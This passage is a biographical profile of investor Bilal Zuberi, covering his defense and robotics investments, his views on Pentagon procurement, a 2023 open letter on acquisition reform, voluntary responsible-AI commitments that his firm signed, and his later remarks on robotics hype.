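Red Glass's only known investments are Nominal and Foundry. Fundable's *Red Glass Ventures* also lists two investments, including one that Red Glass led, but names only Foundry. Neither Nominal nor Foundry works solely for the military, though both may sell to it. Red Glass hasn't disclosed how much it invested in either company, so defense's share of the money can't be calculated.

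### The Lemelson Foundation

Zuberi also advises the Lemelson Foundation, a charity in Portland, Oregon, that the inventor Jerome Lemelson and his wife Dorothy set up in the 1990s. It supports education for young inventors and helps people build businesses from inventions. The foundation says he serves on its advisory committee, which Lux calls an advisory board, and he held the position by May 2025.

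## His writing and interviews on defense, ethics and AI

Zuberi publishes essays under the name BZ Notes on Medium, a blogging site, and posts on X as @bznotes. His fullest public remarks on defense date from 2023, when he was at Lux. Since founding Red Glass he has talked mostly about AI in the physical world. His main outlets and appearances are:

- BZ Notes, where, according to the Yespress profile, he has written for years. Its essays include "Own the Problem, Not Just the Solution" and "Advice May Be Cheap, but Take It".
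- @bznotes, where he comments on companies he has backed, new technology and defense policy.
- *Building the Base*, the defense podcast, in 2023, soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March.
- *Accelerate Defense*, a podcast from ACME General Corp., while he was a general partner at Lux.
- A podcast from the venture firm Village Global, also during his Lux years, on space and defense companies, American investment in China and working with the government.
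- *The Full Ratchet*, a podcast about venture capital, on how deep tech companies keep competitors out.
- Post Money's *What Happens When AI Enters the Physical World* and Cobot's *Deployed*, both after he left Lux.

### Advice for founders

"Own the Problem, Not Just the Solution" is aimed at scientists who have an invention and are looking for a buyer. According to Antoine Buteau, who has summarized Zuberi's essays and interviews, the argument is that a team committed to a customer's problem can change its technology and still have a business, so it has several routes from research to a product. In January 2023, Zuberi (2023) recommended an article by Tyler Lancaster that extended the idea to climate software, and said he advocated the approach especially in deep tech.

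A startup might invent a membrane that cleans factory wastewater but keeps clogging. A team attached to the membrane may spend another year trying to fix it, while one focused on lowering the factory's disposal bill could buy an ordinary membrane and write software that runs it more efficiently. But anyone can buy an ordinary membrane, and an invention is often a deep tech startup's only advantage. The advice therefore works best early, before the company has spent most of its money on one technology.

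GEO2 did roughly the opposite, keeping its fiber process and looking for new problems to solve with it.

In "Advice May Be Cheap, but Take It", Zuberi tells founders to seek out, before a crisis, people who have faced similar problems, and to listen to them even if they then choose a different course.

### Why he invests in defense

On Building the Base, Zuberi said he felt he had to contribute something to the United States because its taxpayers had paid for his education. He also said that American troops in Iraq had welded plates under their vehicles to survive roadside bombs, but the countries that now worried him, such as China and Iran, could fight with robots, AI and cyberattacks. He added that private companies were developing most of the new technology in those fields. He named defense, generative AI and climate technology as the three areas attracting the most investor interest.

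He gave a more commercial account in Business Insider's *Meet the 22 investors to know in robotics and physical AI* (2026). He said that he and a few other investors noticed nearly two decades ago that most venture firms were ignoring whole industries, including energy, defense and 3D printing. His early record supports this account better for energy than for defense, since only one of the six companies Lux named from his General Catalyst years had an obvious military use.

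He also told Building the Base, "I mostly invest in industries that I wish did not need to exist." His example was an early investment in gun and bomb detection, evidently Evolv, which he said was saving lives. About 20 months later, the FTC accused Evolv of overstating what its scanners could do. "Mostly" is also an exaggeration, because his investments include contract software and solar panels, which few people wish were unnecessary.

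Some of his security investments don't depend on the Pentagon. On Post Money he described how a government's cyberweapon, presumably the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, created a market for protecting industrial machinery. Factory and utility operators realized that an attacker could break physical equipment through its control software, and that many of their machines were running without security updates. At Lux, Zuberi backed Nozomi Networks, which finds such machines and which Mitsubishi Electric acquired in a billion-dollar deal.

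### How he thinks the Pentagon should buy technology

Zuberi starts his complaint by noting that consumers now get new technology before the military does. The internet and GPS began as military projects and reached consumers years later. Smartphones went to consumers first, then to companies and only then to the armed forces, so he had an iPhone before four-star generals did. To get the newest technology, the military now has to buy it from companies that can survive without military customers.

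He told Building the Base that the large defense contractors had tried to turn startups into a small research arm and buy them for $10 million to $30 million once their technology worked. A venture firm with a 15% stake would get only $4.5 million from a $30 million sale.

He was equally critical of the Pentagon's habit of spreading small grants among hundreds or thousands of companies. He didn't object to such grants as a way to create jobs or pay for research, but he didn't want officials to confuse them with getting equipment to soldiers. With $100 million, for example, an agency could give 500 companies $200,000 each, enough to pay one engineer for about a year, or give five companies $20 million each, enough to start making something. The second choice is riskier for the official, who may pick the wrong five companies.

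Zuberi makes a related point that a technology becomes a product only when a customer is willing to pay for it. In Buteau's summary, he adds that customers have to buy repeatedly, and that a grant or a single contract doesn't prove there is a market. The way the Pentagon budgets can leave a startup with a satisfied user but no second sale. A Navy research office might pay $2 million to try out ten drones and be delighted with them, but an order for the next hundred usually has to come from a separate procurement budget, which other officials control and may have committed already.

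He therefore advised founders to start by hiring someone who can find buyers in the Pentagon and work out what they need, much as a product manager does in a software company. He said the Pentagon has hundreds or thousands of possible buyers, and some officials have small budgets of their own and want to help. A retired general on the board, a lobbying firm and a Washington sales chief can come later. He warned that a startup without military contacts can easily hire the wrong person and lose two or three years, by which time it may have run out of money.

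Zuberi said startups lose defense contracts because they don't employ people in at least six states, which would give 12 senators a reason to support them. He also said the Defense Department had corruption and very little accountability for its budget of almost $1 trillion. He would like the department to work more like a company, with a board of directors and executives who are free to reorganize it. But Congress already does part of a board's job, and its members care about jobs in their own states. A new board would not stop those jobs from influencing contracts unless Congress gave up some of its control over the money.

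Zuberi said that only two big companies had come out of the private sector to serve national security in the previous 20 or 30 years, SpaceX and the data analysis software maker Palantir, and that they had done so "in spite of the DoD". Both companies sued for the right to compete for military contracts, SpaceX against the Air Force in 2014 and Palantir against the Army in 2016. But government money mattered a great deal to SpaceX, which was close to bankruptcy when it won a $1.6 billion cargo contract from NASA in 2008. Zuberi acknowledged that Elon Musk's own fortune could not have built the company.

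### The open letter of June 2023

A few months after that interview, Zuberi, Brown and colleagues sent an open letter to Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, asking for changes in how the military buys technology. Zuberi signed as a general partner of Lux. The other signatories included Michael Brown of Shield Capital, Aki Jain of Palantir and Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, Zuberi's former firm. Thirteen executives and investors took part, and Breaking Defense (2023) listed their main requests:

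- a stronger Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley
- a federal contracting website that is easier to use
- less rigid accounting rules for contractors
- more generous grants from the government's small-business research program
- a $250 million "bridge fund" to carry new technology from field tests to production
- another $20 billion a year for buying equipment

The bridge fund addresses the gap between a successful trial and a real order. The Pentagon starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money. A startup that spends $1.5 million a month would need $36 million to operate for that long, so $250 million would fund about seven such companies. The extra $20 billion is 80 times the $250 million and would have added roughly 2% to the defense budget.

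Larger awards to fewer companies would satisfy both the letter's request for more generous grants and Zuberi's criticism of small ones. The letter had 13 signatories, so it may not match his views exactly. Zuberi made the central complaint himself to the Financial Times, in a remark quoted by Business 2 Community. He said the technology to win wars exists in the private sector, "but we don't have a mechanism to get it into the government".

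The signatories also stood to profit. Applied Intuition, which Zuberi had backed, announced the letter in *Leading Defense Technology Companies and Investors Pen Open Letter Urging Acquisition Reform* (2023), and Business 2 Community described it as lobbying by investors to protect the billions they had put into defense startups. This financial interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, but the people best placed to describe the Pentagon's faults were also among those who would earn the most if it fixed them.

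The Pentagon has since moved closer to their position. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, set out plans to overhaul military buying and put it on a "wartime footing", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that many former Silicon Valley executives now hold senior posts in the department. Zuberi had called for a "wartime stance" more than two years earlier on Building the Base, but so had many others, and there is no sign that his appeal had any effect.

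### Money and influence

Critics of venture-funded defense companies see this closeness as the problem. In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that Silicon Valley had won its way back into the Pentagon through money and relationships as well as ideas. It reported that defense contractors working with AI had given generously to elected officials, well beyond the large technology companies' conspicuous donations to Donald Trump's re-election campaign. It acknowledged that the companies it examined received only a small share of the Pentagon's budget.

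This criticism weakens Zuberi's own test of a good product. In a market with many buyers, repeated sales are strong evidence that something works, because thousands of customers are unlikely to make the same mistake. But a military drone may have only one important buyer, and if donations or friendships influence that buyer, repeat orders may show only that the company has good connections.

Zuberi doesn't appear to have answered the *Bulletin*. His earlier remarks offer part of a reply, since the older contractors already win votes in Congress by spreading jobs across states, and a startup that stays out of Washington leaves that influence to them. He told *Building the Base* that founders have to "pound the streets in DC" because officials need to trust them. But on *The Full Ratchet*, according to Buteau, he listed government relationships among a deep tech company's possible protections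 against competitors. Critics object that such relationships can protect a company whether or not it has the better product.

### November 2023: the AI commitments and the Pirate Wires dispute

In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit whose founders include Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst, published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for startups and their investors. Lux and about 35 other investment firms signed. The five commitments ask a company to:

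1. secure support for responsible AI throughout the organization, including internal rules for overseeing it
2. build trust through transparency, by documenting how and why it builds or adopts AI systems
3. forecast the risks and benefits of its technology
4. audit and test its products for safety, including with deliberate attempts to make them fail
5. keep improving its safeguards and check whether they work

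The investors agreed to encourage the companies they own shares in to adopt these practices, and to consider the practices before making new investments. The commitments carry no penalty, so their effect depends on how hard each investor pushes companies to follow them. The fourth would matter most for a company such as Evolv. Lux signed as a firm, so its signature doesn't show what Zuberi thought of the text or whether he took part in the decision.

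That same week he was in a public quarrel over ethics. On November 16, Pirate Wires (2023), a publication about technology and politics founded by Mike Solana of the venture firm Founders Fund, attacked a post Zuberi had written the day before. It called the post "deeply stupid" and placed him among "tech industry wannabes" who seek the approval of journalists hostile to technology. The free part of the article stops before the post, so it doesn't show whether the criticism was fair. There is no evidence that the post concerned the AI commitments. Zuberi has argued on a podcast that the media isn't really against the technology industry, so he and Pirate Wires disagree on at least that point.

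### AI regulation, weapons and risk

In his most recent published warning about AI, Zuberi told Business Insider in June 2026 that robotics was "overheated, overcrowded" and near the top of its hype curve, and that people would lose money. Robotics and physical AI startups had raised more than $23 billion that year by mid-June, compared with $26 billion in all of 2025 and about $4 billion in 2019. In the same article, Jeremy Levine and Talia Goldberg of Bessemer Venture Partners said that too little money was going into robotics for the size of the opportunity. They expect defense to produce the first robotics companies to list at more than $50 billion.

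He is still investing in the field. Business Insider reported that, besides Foundry Robotics, he has backed two robotics startups he hasn't named, one developing a general AI model for robots and the other working on training data. An overheated market is a particular problem for an investor at this stage because it raises the price of a first stake. If Foundry's investors received a fifth of the company for their $19 million, they valued it at $95 million. It would have to be worth $950 million to return ten times their money, and more if later rounds diluted their shares.

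As of 2026, Zuberi doesn't appear to have taken a public position on autonomous weapons, particular AI laws or the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. Autonomous weapons bear directly on the military work of Saildrone and Applied Intuition, which he backed at Lux.

He has discussed on a podcast whether AI is headed for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules in their own favor, but his answer isn't clear from the published summary. For example, a mandatory $5 million safety audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $5 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a startup with $10 million. Rules like that would hurt most of the companies a seed investor backs, though they could help a few. Zuberi told *The Full Ratchet* that knowledge of regulation can protect a deep tech company from competitors.

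His clearest statement on the duties of technologists comes from Building the Base. He said people had regarded programmers as harmless eccentrics until the companies they built began to affect elections, and he mentioned Mark Zuckerberg and the sharing of user data. He argued that technologists need to admit they don't know how government works, and to learn how their products affect the rest of the world and what elected officials are responsible for.
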